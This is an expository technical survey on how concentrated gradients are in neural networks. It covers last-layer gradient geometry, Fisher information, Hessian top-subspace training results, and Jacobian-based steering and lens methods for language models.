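The formula for a token's gradient at the final hidden state h takes only two steps to derive. Let W be the output matrix, so that the logits are Wh, and let uₜ be the unembedding vector of token t. The log-probability of token y is

log p(y) = u_y·h − log Σₜ exp(uₜ·h).

The gradient of the first term is u_y. The gradient of the second, without its minus sign, is Σₜ p(t)uₜ, the average of all the unembedding vectors weighted by probability. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) derives the geometry of the last layer from the same expression. If m is this average,

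g = u_y − m.

This is the formula (1 − p)(u − ū) from the previous section, except that the average now includes y itself.

In an example vocabulary of three tokens, A, B and C have unembedding vectors (2, 0), (0, 2) and (0, −2). At the hidden state h = (0.347, 0), the tokens have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the probability-weighted mean of their unembedding vectors is m = (1, 0). The gradients of the three log-probabilities with respect to h are (1, 0), (−1, 2) and (−1, −2).

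The prompt affects g only through m. If two prompts make the same tokens plausible, the gradient for a given token is nearly the same after both. A singular value decomposition at the last layer therefore largely summarises the output vocabulary, because it finds the directions that separate the chosen tokens from their usual alternatives. If a set of toxic tokens gives concentrated gradients at this layer, that may be because their unembedding vectors are similar. Repeating the calculation with a random set of equally common tokens would be a useful control.

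A low rank compared with the size of the vocabulary is not evidence of concentration either, because multiplying by Wᵀ reduces the gradient with respect to the logits from one entry per token in the vocabulary to d entries. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) argues that this compression discards much of the training signal. *Does the LM Head Create a Harmful Gradient Bottleneck?* (2026) replies that the missing part still reaches the weights of the output matrix. Neither argument affects the search for influential directions, because the missing part corresponds to logit changes that no change to h could produce.

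The average m cancels in a difference of two logits. One of the three margins among A, B and C is the sum of the other two, so their gradients span exactly two dimensions across all prompts, unless the three unembedding vectors lie on a line. Margins among n tokens span at most n − 1 dimensions. If the three vectors form an equilateral triangle, the normalised matrix C has two eigenvalues of 0.5 and the rest are zero. Because the two nonzero eigenvalues are equal, no individual direction within the plane is stable, although the plane itself is perfectly stable.

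### The final normalisation layer

The formulas above apply to the rescaled hidden state. Let r be the hidden state before the final normalisation layer rescales it. Llama and Mistral models divide r by its root-mean-square size s and multiply each entry by a learned weight. If D is the diagonal matrix of these weights, then h = Dr/s, apart from a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Let a be the gradient with respect to h and r̂ the unit vector along r. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to r is

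g = (1/s) × [Da − (r̂·Da) r̂].

Scaling the rows of G to length one cancels the factor 1/s, and D is the same for every prompt. The subtracted term, which is the part of Da along r, differs between prompts. The three margins still span a plane for each prompt, but the plane tilts between prompts, so a decomposition over many prompts can yield more than two dimensions. The tilt is small if the hidden states are nearly perpendicular to the differences between the unembedding vectors, after weighting by D.

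The formula also makes g exactly perpendicular to r, because multiplying r by a constant leaves h unchanged. This has an odd consequence for removal. Suppose the dominant subspace contains the whole gradient, so that Pg = g. Replacing r with r − βPr then changes the loss, to first order, by

−β g·Pr = −β (Pg)·r = −β g·r = 0.

For example, let r = (3, 4) and Da = (1, 0). The gradient lies along (0.8, −0.6), and r has no component in that direction to remove. So removing a subspace that contains an example's whole gradient has no first-order effect on that example, if the removal happens before the final normalisation. Any effect of removing a subspace there must come from the part of the gradient outside it or from higher-order terms.

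GPT-2 models also subtract the average entry of r, but this doesn't change the conclusion. In the toxicity study, the subspace for GPT-2 Medium was the whole space, so removal before the normalisation would have changed nothing. Reports of a removal at the last layer should therefore state whether it happened before or after the normalisation.

### Earlier layers

At an earlier layer, let J be the Jacobian of the logits with respect to the hidden state. It has one row per token, and each row is the gradient of that token's logit. Let p be the vector of all the probabilities and o the vector with a 1 for token y and 0 for every other token. Then

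g = Jᵀ(o − p).

The rows of J thus take the place of the unembedding vectors, and at the last layer, after normalisation, J is simply W.

J depends on the prompt because attention weights and feedforward activations change with the text. The same token can therefore have quite different gradients after two prompts, even if the model gives the same next-token probabilities after both. For any one prompt, the gradients of three-way margins still span at most two dimensions. Gao and colleagues allowed larger ranks because this plane can vary across prompts, and the ranks they chose, from 4 to 16, partly reflect how much it varies. The mathematics puts no useful limit on this variation, so we have to measure whether gradients at earlier layers are concentrated.

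### The link to Fisher information

Averaging over tokens that the model itself would produce connects these gradients to a standard quantity in statistics. Fix one prompt and draw y at random from the model's own distribution. The average of o is then p, and the average of ooᵀ is diag(p), the diagonal matrix with the probabilities as its entries. It follows that

E[(o − p)(o − p)ᵀ] = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

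and multiplying by Jᵀ on the left and J on the right gives

E[ggᵀ] = Jᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J.

This is the Fisher information matrix F of the next-token distribution with respect to the hidden state. The average gradient E[g] is zero, so centring would make no difference.

F measures how much a small change to the hidden state alters the whole prediction. For a change e, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the old and new distributions, a standard measure of how much they differ, is about ½eᵀFe. Picozzi (2026), in *The information geometry of large language models is shared, learned, and controllable*, tested this formula on 99 combinations of model, depth and prompt, using 11 models with up to 1.5 billion parameters. For small changes, the ratio of the measured divergence to the predicted one had a median of 1.000 and ranged from 0.948 to 1.224.

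*The Information Geometry of Softmax* (2026) studied this geometry at the last layer and left earlier layers to future work. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) extended it to earlier layers and proved that F is also the generalised Gauss–Newton matrix, an approximation to the Hessian of the loss. The exact Hessian of −log p(y) with respect to the hidden state is F plus a term from the curvature of the logits. At the last layer, after normalisation, the logits are linear in h, so the extra term vanishes and F is the exact Hessian for every token. *A Markov Categorical Framework for Language Modeling* (2025) makes the same identification and shows that the rank of F is at most d or the vocabulary size minus one, whichever is smaller.

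The effective rank of F is often lower. If nearly all the probability falls on five tokens, F lies mostly in four dimensions at any layer, so a confident prediction is enough to concentrate F in a few directions for a single prompt. Different prompts make different tokens plausible, so the average of F over many prompts can still spread across many directions.

### Why a fixed target gives a different matrix

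The gradient matrix G doesn't usually estimate F, because the researcher chooses the target tokens. In the three-token example, weighting the gradients by the model's probabilities gives

F = ½(1, 0)(1, 0)ᵀ + ¼(−1, 2)(−1, 2)ᵀ + ¼(−1, −2)(−1, −2)ᵀ = diag(1, 2).

The prediction as a whole is most sensitive along the second axis, where movement shifts probability between B and C. If the researcher always uses A as the target, however, the matrix is diag(1, 0), with all the sensitivity on the first axis, because a small move along the second axis leaves the probability of A unchanged to first order.

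Normalising each gradient to length one also changes the result. With tokens drawn from the model's distribution, it becomes diag(0.6, 0.4), so the first axis now has the larger eigenvalue.

Singh and colleagues took tokens from the model's own continuations, but they kept only the toxic ones and normalised the gradients. Either choice alone breaks the identity, so they were not estimating F. This isn't a mistake, since F would mix toxicity with every other way the prediction can change. But results about F, such as Picozzi's test, don't carry over to a toxicity subspace.

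A large derivative for the target token also doesn't make a direction selective, because the same step may change the probabilities of many other tokens. To limit these changes, Wang and colleagues move along F⁻¹q, where q is the gradient of the score they want to change and F has a small correction to make it invertible. This direction gives the required first-order change in the score while moving the whole prediction as little as possible. They tested it on verb forms, such as changing "run" to "runs". For the same change in verb form, stepping along q typically disturbed the rest of the distribution 1.3 times as much as stepping along F⁻¹q in GPT-2 Small. At early and middle layers, the ratio was 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B.

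### Large changes, signs and meanings

None of these results guarantees that a direction will work over a large step. In the three-token example, the first-order formula predicts that a step of length t along the first axis raises log p(A) by t. The true increase is 0.095 for t = 0.1 but only 0.57 for t = 1, where the formula would give A an impossible probability of 1.36. Engineers partly avoid this problem by sampling gradients across the whole range of inputs they care about. But in a language model, the sampled hidden states come from ordinary runs, and a strong intervention can push the state far from all of them.

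The theory also does not guarantee that a small step along an influential direction will change the output with the same sign at every point. For f(x) = x², with x spread evenly between −1 and 1, the mean squared derivative is 4/3 but the mean derivative is zero. A small increase in x lowers f when x is negative and raises it when x is positive.

The subspace also depends on how the entries of the hidden state are scaled. Picozzi points out that a model's behaviour doesn't determine a coordinate system for its activations. If someone multiplies one entry of the hidden state by ten and divides the later weights applied to it by ten, the model's outputs stay the same. But every gradient becomes ten times smaller in that entry, so the dominant subspace can change. Engineers usually rescale their inputs to a common range first, and Glaws, Constantine and colleagues (2018), in *Dimension reduction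 in MHD power generation models*, also assume that the inputs vary independently. The entries of a hidden state satisfy neither condition in general.

Even a stable direction may have no meaning that a person can recognise. *Global sensitivity metrics from active subspaces* gives the example of a climate model whose important direction is three times a cloud parameter plus two times a radiation parameter. A climate scientist at least knows what the two parameters are, whereas the entries of a hidden state have no names. At the last layer, a researcher can list the tokens whose unembedding vectors align best with a direction, but even a list full of insults would show only that the direction makes those tokens more likely.

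## Measurements in training: gradients of the weights

The best-known measurements of how concentrated gradients are in real networks come from research on training. These are measurements of gradients with respect to the weights, mostly in networks that sort small images into ten classes. We therefore need to know why gradients concentrate in those networks before expecting the same of gradients with respect to the hidden states of a language model.

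### One direction per class

The classic result comes from Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer (2018), in *Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace*. They trained networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which estimates the gradient at each step from a small random batch of examples. A network with two hidden layers of 100 units learned to recognise the handwritten digits of MNIST. A small convolutional network and ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, learned to sort the photographs of CIFAR10 into ten classes. Gur-Ari and colleagues measured the gradient over the whole training set, so the measured gradient had no sampling noise, although the training steps that produced the weights did.

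They compared the gradient with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its eigenvectors with large eigenvalues are the directions in which the loss curves most sharply. Earlier studies had found that, in a network with k classes, about k eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. Gur-Ari and colleagues defined the top subspace as the span of the k eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues and measured

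f = |g_top|² / |g|²,

where g_top is the part of the gradient g inside that subspace. This is a captured fraction, but for a single gradient and for a subspace that comes from curvature.

In all three networks, f started small and rose close to 1 early in training. Before training, the top 20 eigenvectors of the MNIST network held 20% of the gradient's squared length. After 50 steps, the top ten held 93% and the next ten held 1%. The network has about 90,000 weights, so ten random directions would hold about 0.01%.

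Eigenvectors of a large Hessian H take a lot of computation to find, so for a wider range of cases they measured the cosine between g and Hg. The average cosine was between 0.86 and 0.99 across nine settings, which included a regression task, random labels and the Adam optimiser. If the eigenvalues outside the top subspace were exactly zero, f would be at least the square of the cosine, so even a cosine of 0.86 would put at least 74% of g's squared length in the top subspace.

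The subspace also changed slowly. Gur-Ari and colleagues compared two moments in training by calculating how much of each later eigenvector lay inside the earlier subspace and averaging the results. From about step 100, this overlap stayed substantial over long stretches of training, whereas the span of the next ten eigenvectors soon changed. Individual eigenvectors sometimes rotated quickly within the top subspace while their span remained stable.

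The number of directions depended on the labels. When the researchers relabelled the ten digits as odd or even, only two large eigenvalues remained, even though the images still formed ten groups. When they instead shuffled the labels at random, there were still ten large eigenvalues.

They inferred from these results that learning may happen in a tiny subspace. If the linear approximation holds, a small step along g_top should lower the loss almost as much as a step along g. They left the direct test, training with g_top alone, to later work.

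The fraction f describes a single vector, the gradient of the average loss. A value near 1 means that this vector lies in directions of high curvature. The fraction does not show whether the gradients of different examples are similar, which the singular values of a gradient matrix measure.

### Where the large eigenvalues come from

*Traces of Class/Cross-Class Structure Pervade Deep Learning Spectra* (Papyan, 2020) studies the gradients of individual examples. It first splits the Hessian into a Fisher information matrix F and a remainder. F is built the same way as for hidden states, but from gradients with respect to the weights, taken for every training image under every possible label. In VGG11, an image classifier with 28 million weights, the Hessian had about ten large eigenvalues on ten-class datasets, and they disappeared when Papyan subtracted F.

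Each gradient in F belongs to a true class and a supposed label, such as a photograph of a cat under the label "dog". Ten classes give 100 such pairs, and averaging the gradients within each pair gives its mean. Averaging these pair means over the wrong labels gives one mean per class. Papyan subtracted the contribution of each kind of mean from F and checked which eigenvalues vanished. Subtracting the class means removed the ten largest eigenvalues, while subtracting the differences among the pair means of each class removed a second cluster of roughly 90 smaller ones. The remaining eigenvalues came from variation among images with the same class and label. The network in this test was trained on only 1,360 images.

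So the few important directions are the averages of a few groups of gradients. Papyan (2019), in *Measurements of Three-Level Hierarchical Structure in the Outliers in the Spectrum*, had already used such averages to approximate the top subspace without computing eigenvectors.

A simplified model makes it clearer why the averages should dominate. Garrod and Keating (2024), in *Unifying Low Dimensional Spectra in Deep Learning*, start from neural collapse, a pattern that often appears late in the training of classifiers. The hidden states of the examples in a class converge towards their mean, and in the version they use, the class means become perpendicular to one another. They replace the early layers of a network with freely adjustable vectors, make the later layers linear, and use a squared-error loss. At the optimum, the Hessian of each intermediate layer has exactly K² nonzero eigenvalues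 for K classes. Each eigenvector is a product of two class means, one from the layer's output and one from its input. Apart from a regularisation term, the gradient combines only the K products that pair a class with itself.

In this account, the gradients are low-dimensional because the task has few classes and the network eventually treats examples within each class almost alike, so their gradients differ little.

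### Training with and without the top subspace

In *Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?*, Song, Ahn and Yun (2024) ran the direct test that Gur-Ari and colleagues had left open. They used 5,000 MNIST images, 5,000 CIFAR10 images and 1,000 sentences labelled by sentiment, with a different kind of network for each dataset, including a small transformer for the sentences. They call the top Hessian subspace the "dominant subspace", but it differs from the dominant subspace of a gradient matrix.

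They trained each network normally until the top subspace held about 90% of the gradient's squared length, averaged over recent steps. They then either projected every update onto the top subspace, recomputed at every step, or removed the top subspace from every update and kept only the small remainder.

The training loss stopped falling when updates were confined to the top subspace, and over a long run it slowly rose. When the top subspace was removed from the updates instead, the loss fell about as fast as in ordinary training. Neither network was near the end of training at the switch, when the CIFAR10 network classified about 53% of its training images correctly and the transformer about 69% of its sentences.

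This is due to the noise in SGD. When Song and colleagues switched from SGD to gradients computed over the whole training set, with a small learning rate, the share of the gradient inside the top subspace dropped to nearly zero. It returned to nearly one when they switched back to SGD. Yet the two methods followed almost the same path through weight space.

They illustrate this with a loss that has only two weights:

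L(x, y) = ½(1000x² + y²).

The loss L is a long valley, steep along x and nearly flat along y. At each step, SGD uses either L + 100xy or L − 100xy, chosen at random, so its gradients are correct on average but noisy at each step. The learning rate is 0.0001.

Suppose that x = 0.01 and y = 0.5. The gradient of L is (10, 0.5), with 99.75% of its squared length along x. But x accounts for only 0.05 of the total loss of 0.175, and y for the other 0.125. The first-order formula predicts that an SGD step along x alone will lower the loss by 0.01. In fact, x moves to 0.004 or 0.014, depending on the noise, and the expected loss rises by 0.003. A step along y alone lowers the loss by only 0.000025, but further steps keep lowering it.

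Without the noise, x would shrink by a tenth at each step and soon reach zero, and the whole gradient would then lie along y. The noise keeps pushing x back up the steep wall, so the gradient keeps pointing across the valley even though the useful movement is along the valley floor.

A large learning rate can also cause this alignment without noise. When Song and colleagues used one with the full training set, the weights bounced between the valley's walls and the gradient again pointed across the valley. Training inside the top subspace still failed. It also failed with Adam, whose ordinary updates lie less in the top subspace. In the transformer, with a nominal learning rate of 0.001, Adam's step per unit of gradient was about 0.0004 inside the subspace and 2.7 outside it.

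Gradient concentration is therefore a poor guide to where training makes progress. Moving within the top subspace can still raise the loss a lot, even though it can barely lower it. Starting from the same point in the example, adding 1 to x, the steep direction, raises the loss by 510, while adding 1 to y raises it by 1.

This asymmetry is the part of the result that is useful for hidden states. A steep direction may work well for making a token less likely, which means raising its negative log-probability. It can do little to make a nearly certain token more likely, however large the derivative looks after normalisation. A difference of two logits has no minimum, so the picture of a valley may not apply to it. The cause of the alignment doesn't carry over to hidden states either, because they aren't reached by thousands of noisy steps down a loss.

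### Replies to Song and colleagues

Later papers have mostly refined the result. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives the exact step sizes at which an update inside or outside the top subspace lowers the expected loss. Whether an update inside the subspace fails therefore depends on the step size. In the two-weight example, halving the learning rate makes the step along x lower the expected loss at that point by 0.00175. The gain doesn't last, because x soon settles into a narrower band of noise.

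*BSFA* (2025) rescaled the two parts of each update instead of deleting one. Rescaling the part inside the top subspace affected the stability of training but had little effect on its overall speed. Rescaling the other part had a marked effect on speed. *Mini-batch Noise Lowers Sharpness via Dominant-Subspace Fluctuations* gives a compatible theoretical account, in which the top subspace is the key to how curvature changes during training, not the main place where the loss falls.

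In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), networks trained without the top subspace from the start often matched or exceeded the accuracy of ordinary SGD on CIFAR10, but training frequently diverged at larger learning rates.

*Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) found that SGD makes no progress when confined to the "bulk" subspace. This does not contradict Song and colleagues, who use "bulk" for everything outside the top subspace. The 2024 paper derives its bulk from a different matrix, which describes how the final weights depend on the initial ones. Training worked nearly as well as usual inside two other subspaces from that matrix, with about 750 and 1,000 dimensions. A network can thus learn in a fairly small subspace, but the size of the gradient does not identify that subspace.

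### Weight gradients in language models

In work on language models, "low-rank gradient" usually refers to the gradient with respect to a weight matrix rather than a hidden state. This gradient is itself a matrix, and it has low rank if a few pairs of singular vectors account for most of it. GaLore, a method from 2024, uses this to save memory. It periodically finds the leading singular directions of each weight matrix's gradient and runs the optimiser within them. Because it keeps updating these directions, the total change to the weights can have a much higher rank than any one projection.

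*Lean and Mean Adaptive Optimization via Subset-Norm and Subspace-Momentum with Convergence Guarantees* (2024) analyses a related design that saves memory by keeping momentum, a running average of past gradients, only inside a chosen subspace. It still uses the rest of the gradient, through plain SGD. Given Song and colleagues' results, this seems the more cautious choice, since the remainder may account for most of the progress in training even if it is small.

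The success of such methods is weak evidence about whether gradients are concentrated across examples, because the rank of one weight gradient is separate from the spread of many. A weight gradient could have full rank, like the identity matrix, and be the same for every example, so that all the gradients lie along one direction in the space of weights. It could also have rank one for every example but point in a new direction each time. A gradient matrix made from hidden-state gradients measures their spread across examples.

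In reinforcement learning, the weight gradient also depends heavily on the training rule. *What are Key Factors for Updates in RL for LLM Reasoning?* (2026) studied a common method in which a model writes several answers and training makes the tokens of the better answers more likely. A clipping rule drops tokens whose probability has moved too far since the model wrote the answer. Unlikely tokens start with the greatest influence because a token's gradient contains the factor 1 − p, where p is the token's probability.

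In Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems, unlikely tokens produced much larger gradients while the model was close to the version that had written the answers. As the model drifted from that version, clipping removed many of these gradients, and those from likely tokens came to dominate. Directions from these weight gradients would therefore partly reflect the clipping rule and the number of updates per batch of answers. Neither effect applies to the gradient matrix, because scaling each hidden-state gradient to length one removes the factor 1 − p, and a fixed model does not drift.

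The same paper compares the directions of two weight gradients by measuring the angles between their leading right singular vectors. These angles measure whether two subspaces agree, but not what share of a gradient lies in them. In the usual layout, where a weight matrix has one row per output, the right singular vectors also describe the layer's inputs, while the information about hidden-state gradients is in the left singular vectors.

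### Inputs and errors

At each position t, a weight gradient is the product of the layer's input xₜ and the gradient δₜ with respect to its output, which Papyan calls the backpropagated error. Over a whole text, these products add up to

∇L = Σₜ δₜxₜᵀ.

The last matrix of a transformer's feedforward block adds its output directly to the hidden state, so for that matrix δₜ is exactly the gradient with respect to the hidden state after the layer.

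The rank of the sum can't exceed the number of dimensions that the errors span, or the number that the inputs span. If hidden-state gradients lie in k dimensions, this weight gradient has rank at most k, so a high rank would rule out low-dimensional hidden-state gradients. A low rank wouldn't establish them, because it could also result from inputs that span few dimensions.

For example, suppose the errors at 100 positions each have length 1 and are all perpendicular to each other. These hidden-state gradients are spread out as much as possible, with 1% of their total squared length along each of 100 directions. Suppose also that each input is the sum of a shared vector of length 3 and an individual vector of length 1, with the individual vectors perpendicular to each other and to the shared vector. The first pair of singular vectors of the weight gradient then accounts for 90% of its squared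 length, and this concentration comes entirely from the inputs.

Real inputs have a shared part of this kind. Papyan traced the largest eigenvalue of the inputs' second-moment matrix to the inputs' overall mean in eight-layer fully connected classifiers.

Summing over positions can also hide directions. If two positions have the same input and opposite errors, their contributions to the weight gradient cancel. In a gradient matrix, they would be separate rows that both count in full, because the decomposition does not depend on the sign of a row.

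The toy model of Gur-Ari and colleagues, a linear classifier in which all examples of a class are identical, shows how both factors contribute. With k perpendicular class vectors, they find k(k − 1) directions in which the loss isn't flat. This is the product of the k possible inputs and the k − 1 dimensions that the errors span, since raising every logit equally doesn't change the loss. Most of the reduction comes from having only k different inputs, which has no counterpart in a gradient matrix.

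Papyan also examined the backpropagated errors alone, in the same eight-layer classifiers, which have 2,048 units per hidden layer. This is the closest that research on training comes to measuring hidden-state gradients. At the deeper layers, about ten eigenvalues of the errors' second-moment matrix were clearly larger than the rest, and they came from the class means. Nearer the input, they were no longer distinct from the others. Papyan kept the errors' original lengths and weighted them by the probabilities of the labels, so the results can't be read as a captured fraction. They are still direct evidence that gradients with respect to hidden values concentrate in a few directions in a trained classifier, and that this concentration weakens towards the input.

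### Ten classes and a whole vocabulary

A language model is also a classifier, with one class for each token in its vocabulary, but the number of classes makes the analogy less helpful. Ten directions span only a small subspace of a 2,048-dimensional space. A vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while the hidden states of a typical model have about 4,096 entries, so one direction per class would fill the entire space. Garrod and Keating's theorem doesn't apply either, because it requires layers at least as wide as the number of classes. A space with 4,096 dimensions can hold at most 4,096 perpendicular class means.

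Neural collapse also requires a network that can fit its training labels almost perfectly. In ordinary text, the same opening can continue in many ways, so it may still be useful for two hidden states that precede the same token to differ. Because a few common tokens make up much of any text, the effective number of classes may be well below the vocabulary size, but the image results give no reason to think it is close to ten.

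The relabelling experiment by Gur-Ari and colleagues is a better guide. When they labelled the digits only as odd or even, the number of large eigenvalues depended on the labels in the loss, not on the ten groups in the data. A behaviour loss based on three answer letters separates few outcomes, however large the model's vocabulary, whereas the loss of a whole text separates tens of thousands. If language models resemble classifiers in this respect, narrow behaviour losses should give concentrated gradients, particularly at late layers, and broad losses should give much more widely spread ones.

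## Measurements in trained language models: gradients of the hidden states

The most direct way to count influential directions is to stack gradients from many examples into a matrix and look at its singular values. Researchers did this for image classifiers in 2016, and Gao and colleagues did it for the hidden states of language models ten years later.

### Decision boundaries in image classifiers

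Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, found patterns of faint noise that each change an image classifier's labels for most photographs when added to them. One pattern, about 4% as long as a typical image vector, changed CaffeNet's labels for 85% of the photographs in a test set.

To explain why one pattern works on so many images, they measured how the classifier's decision boundaries are oriented. For each photograph, they found the shortest change that altered its label. This change is perpendicular to the boundary between the old class and the new one. They scaled each of these changes to length one, stacked them in a matrix and computed its singular values.

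This is very nearly a gradient matrix. Two classes have equal logits on the boundary between them, so the direction perpendicular to the boundary is the gradient of the difference between those logits. However, the gradient is taken with respect to the pixels, and at a point on the boundary rather than at the original photograph.

The singular values fell quickly, while those of random unit vectors fell slowly. A linear classifier with two classes would have only one boundary direction, so its matrix would have rank one. CaffeNet has 1,000 classes, and even a linear classifier with that many could have boundary directions spanning 999 dimensions. The fast decay is therefore a finding about the trained network rather than a consequence of the number of classes.

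Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues then drew a random vector from the span of the first 100 singular vectors, with the same length as their noise pattern. Adding this vector changed the labels of nearly 38% of photographs that they had not used in the decomposition. A random vector from the whole pixel space changed 10%.

They concluded that a low-dimensional subspace contains most of the boundary directions, but the 38% figure could occur even if it did not. By their estimates, the nearest boundary is typically about 50 units from a photograph, and the added vectors are 2,000 units long. In a space of about 150,000 pixel values, a random vector of that length typically moves the image only 5 units towards or away from the boundary. Within a 100-dimensional subspace that contained the whole boundary direction, it would typically move the image about 200 units. If the subspace contained only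 6% of the direction's squared length, the typical movement would still be about 50 units, which is the typical distance to the boundary. The experiment shows that the subspace is much more influential than a random one, but showing how much of the gradients it contains would require a captured fraction.

### Three answer letters

Gao and colleagues measured captured fractions for four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using prompts from NormBank, a dataset of social norms. Each prompt describes a behaviour in a setting, such as an engineer or a chef cooking food on a boat, and asks whether it is taboo, normal or expected. The model answers with A, B or C. The behaviour losses are the three pairwise differences between the logits of these letters.

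The researchers used at most 32 validation prompts for each pair of labels to choose the rank. No validation prompt had the same combination of setting and behaviour as a training prompt. The last column of this table gives the average share that a randomly oriented subspace of the same rank would capture.

| Model | Rank | Captured fraction on validation prompts | Random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|
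| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 95.3% | 0.10% |
| Mistral-7B | 8 | 92.3% | 0.20% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 8 | 93.8% | 0.22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 16 | 92.0% | 0.45% |

These gradients are highly concentrated in a few directions. The ranks in the table are upper limits, because Gao and colleagues tested their 90% threshold only at ranks 2, 4, 8 and 16. Reaching that threshold takes three or four directions in Llama, five to eight in Mistral and Gemma, and nine to sixteen in Qwen. The width of the hidden states doesn't explain the difference between models, since Gemma and Qwen both have 3,584 entries.

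However, the task makes a low rank likely. For any one prompt, the three gradients span only two dimensions, and the prompts vary little in form. Each one presents a scenario, a question, a list of three options and the word "Answer:". Gao and colleagues take the gradient at the end of the prompt, where the wording is always the same, and about three quarters of the way through the model's layers. The remaining layers therefore do much the same computation each time, turning a nearly completed decision into one of three letters.

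The validation prompts share this format, so the captured fractions show that the subspace generalises to new scenarios, but not to new kinds of question. The part of a steering vector inside the subspace also affected answers labelled X, Y and Z or 1, 2 and 3, though less strongly, which is some indirect evidence that the subspace isn't tied entirely to the original letters. A direct test would measure how much of the gradients from these other formats the original subspace captures.

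### From one behaviour to the whole Jacobian

Another approach is to find the changes to a hidden state that have the largest effect on everything that follows, without choosing a particular behaviour. This requires the Jacobian J of a later vector with respect to an earlier one. Its leading right singular vectors are the directions in which a small change to the earlier vector changes the later one most.

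The two approaches are closely related. Suppose we pick a behaviour at random by letting the loss be u·h, where h is the later vector and the entries of u are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance one. The gradient with respect to the earlier vector is Jᵀu, and its average outer product is

E[Jᵀu uᵀJ] = JᵀE[uuᵀ]J = JᵀJ.

The eigenvectors of JᵀJ are the right singular vectors of J, so decomposing the Jacobian is equivalent to decomposing the gradients of randomly chosen linear behaviours, as long as the gradients keep their original lengths. A loss based on three letters uses only two of the dimensions of u at the final hidden state, so the whole Jacobian should generally have more influential directions.

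Three methods decompose or average Jacobians in language models, and they differ in what they differentiate.

| Method | Derivative | Averaged over | Dimensionality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detached Jacobian | output vector with respect to each input token's vector, with some factors frozen | nothing | close to 1 for the first token |
| Power steering | later hidden state with respect to an earlier one | nothing, in the basic version | set by the user |
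| Jacobian lens | final hidden state with respect to an earlier one | token positions and 1,000 prompts | possibly the full width of the model |

### The detached Jacobian

Golden's *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) rewrites a model's computation on one input as a linear function. Many operations in a language model have the form A(x) multiplied by x, where A(x) depends on the input. For example, the Swish function used in some feedforward blocks is sigmoid(x) × x. Golden treats A(x) as a constant during differentiation, along with the attention weights and the quantity that normalisation layers divide by. The result is one matrix per input token, called the detached Jacobian. Multiplying each matrix by its token's initial vector and adding the products reproduces the model's output vector, with a relative error below 10⁻¹³ at double precision.

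Golden measures the dimensionality of these matrices by their stable rank, which is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. It equals 1 if only one singular value is nonzero, and n if n singular values are equal and the rest are zero. Across 100 short phrases, the matrix for the first token had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. The first singular direction therefore accounted for about 99% of the sum of squared singular values in Qwen and 94% in Llama. The figures for the two models aren't strictly comparable, because Llama places a special token before the text and Qwen doesn't. The matrices for later tokens had higher stable ranks in Qwen than in Llama.

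*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reported very low ranks in models with up to 70 billion parameters, using the text "The bridge out of Marin is the".

These results are weaker evidence about gradients than they might appear, because freezing part of the computation changes the derivative. At x = 1, the Swish function equals 0.731. The detached derivative, computed with part of the function frozen, is also 0.731, so multiplying it by x gives the right output. The ordinary derivative is 0.928. If x increases to 1.1, the output increases by 0.094. The estimated increase is 0.093 using the ordinary derivative, but only 0.073 using the detached one. The detached Jacobian shows how the model's output can be written as a sum, but it is a poor guide to the effect of a small intervention.

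Each rank is also for a single input, so the ranks don't show how many directions a set of prompts would involve. Golden found that the leading output directions depend on the text. For "Should have known", the leading direction in both models corresponded to tokens such as "better", while for "To see" it corresponded to words such as "the" and "a". Golden also notes that the matrix changes greatly a short distance from the input.

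### Power steering

Power steering uses the ordinary Jacobian between the hidden states of two layers, usually for a single prompt, and takes its right singular vectors as steering vectors. With d = 4096, this Jacobian has 16.8 million entries for each pair of positions, and computing all of them would take 4,096 backward passes.

Power iteration finds the leading directions without computing the full matrix. It starts with a random vector v, replaces it with JᵀJv, rescales the result to length one and repeats. Automatic differentiation can compute both Jv and Jᵀ(Jv) without forming J. Each repetition multiplies the component of v along each right singular vector by the square of the corresponding singular value, so the leading direction comes to dominate. For example, if the squared singular values are 5.10 and 2.40, five repetitions make the second component about 43 times smaller relative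 to the first. If the two values are nearly equal, separating the directions takes many more repetitions. To find several directions, the researcher runs several vectors at once and makes them perpendicular to one another after each repetition.

The idea also has a precedent in image classification. *Art of singular vectors and universal adversarial perturbations* (2017) applied a generalised power method to the Jacobians of a classifier's intermediate layers and used the resulting vectors as universal noise patterns. The method had to be generalised because such patterns are usually limited in how much they change any single pixel, rather than in Euclidean length. Golden uses Lanczos iteration, a relative of power iteration, to find the top 16 singular vectors of the detached Jacobian for inputs of up to 100 tokens.

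Power steering does not measure dimensionality, because the user decides in advance how many vectors to find. A researcher also can't compute a captured fraction from the leading singular values alone, because it requires the sum of all the squared singular values. They could estimate that sum with little compute by averaging |Jv|² over random vectors v whose entries are independent with mean zero and variance one. Reporting this estimate alongside the leading singular values would make power steering a measurement of concentration.

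### Averaging the Jacobian over contexts

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, to read hidden states. The method differentiates the final layer's hidden state at one position with respect to an earlier layer's hidden state at the same or an earlier position. It then averages the resulting Jacobians over these pairs of positions and over 1,000 prompts resembling pretraining text, which gives one d by d matrix for each layer.

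Multiplying this matrix by the output matrix gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. Apart from the effect of the final normalisation layer, each of these J-lens vectors is the average gradient of its token's logit over current and future positions. For instance, a hidden state that aligns strongly with the vector for "bug" tends to make the model more likely to write "bug", now or later.

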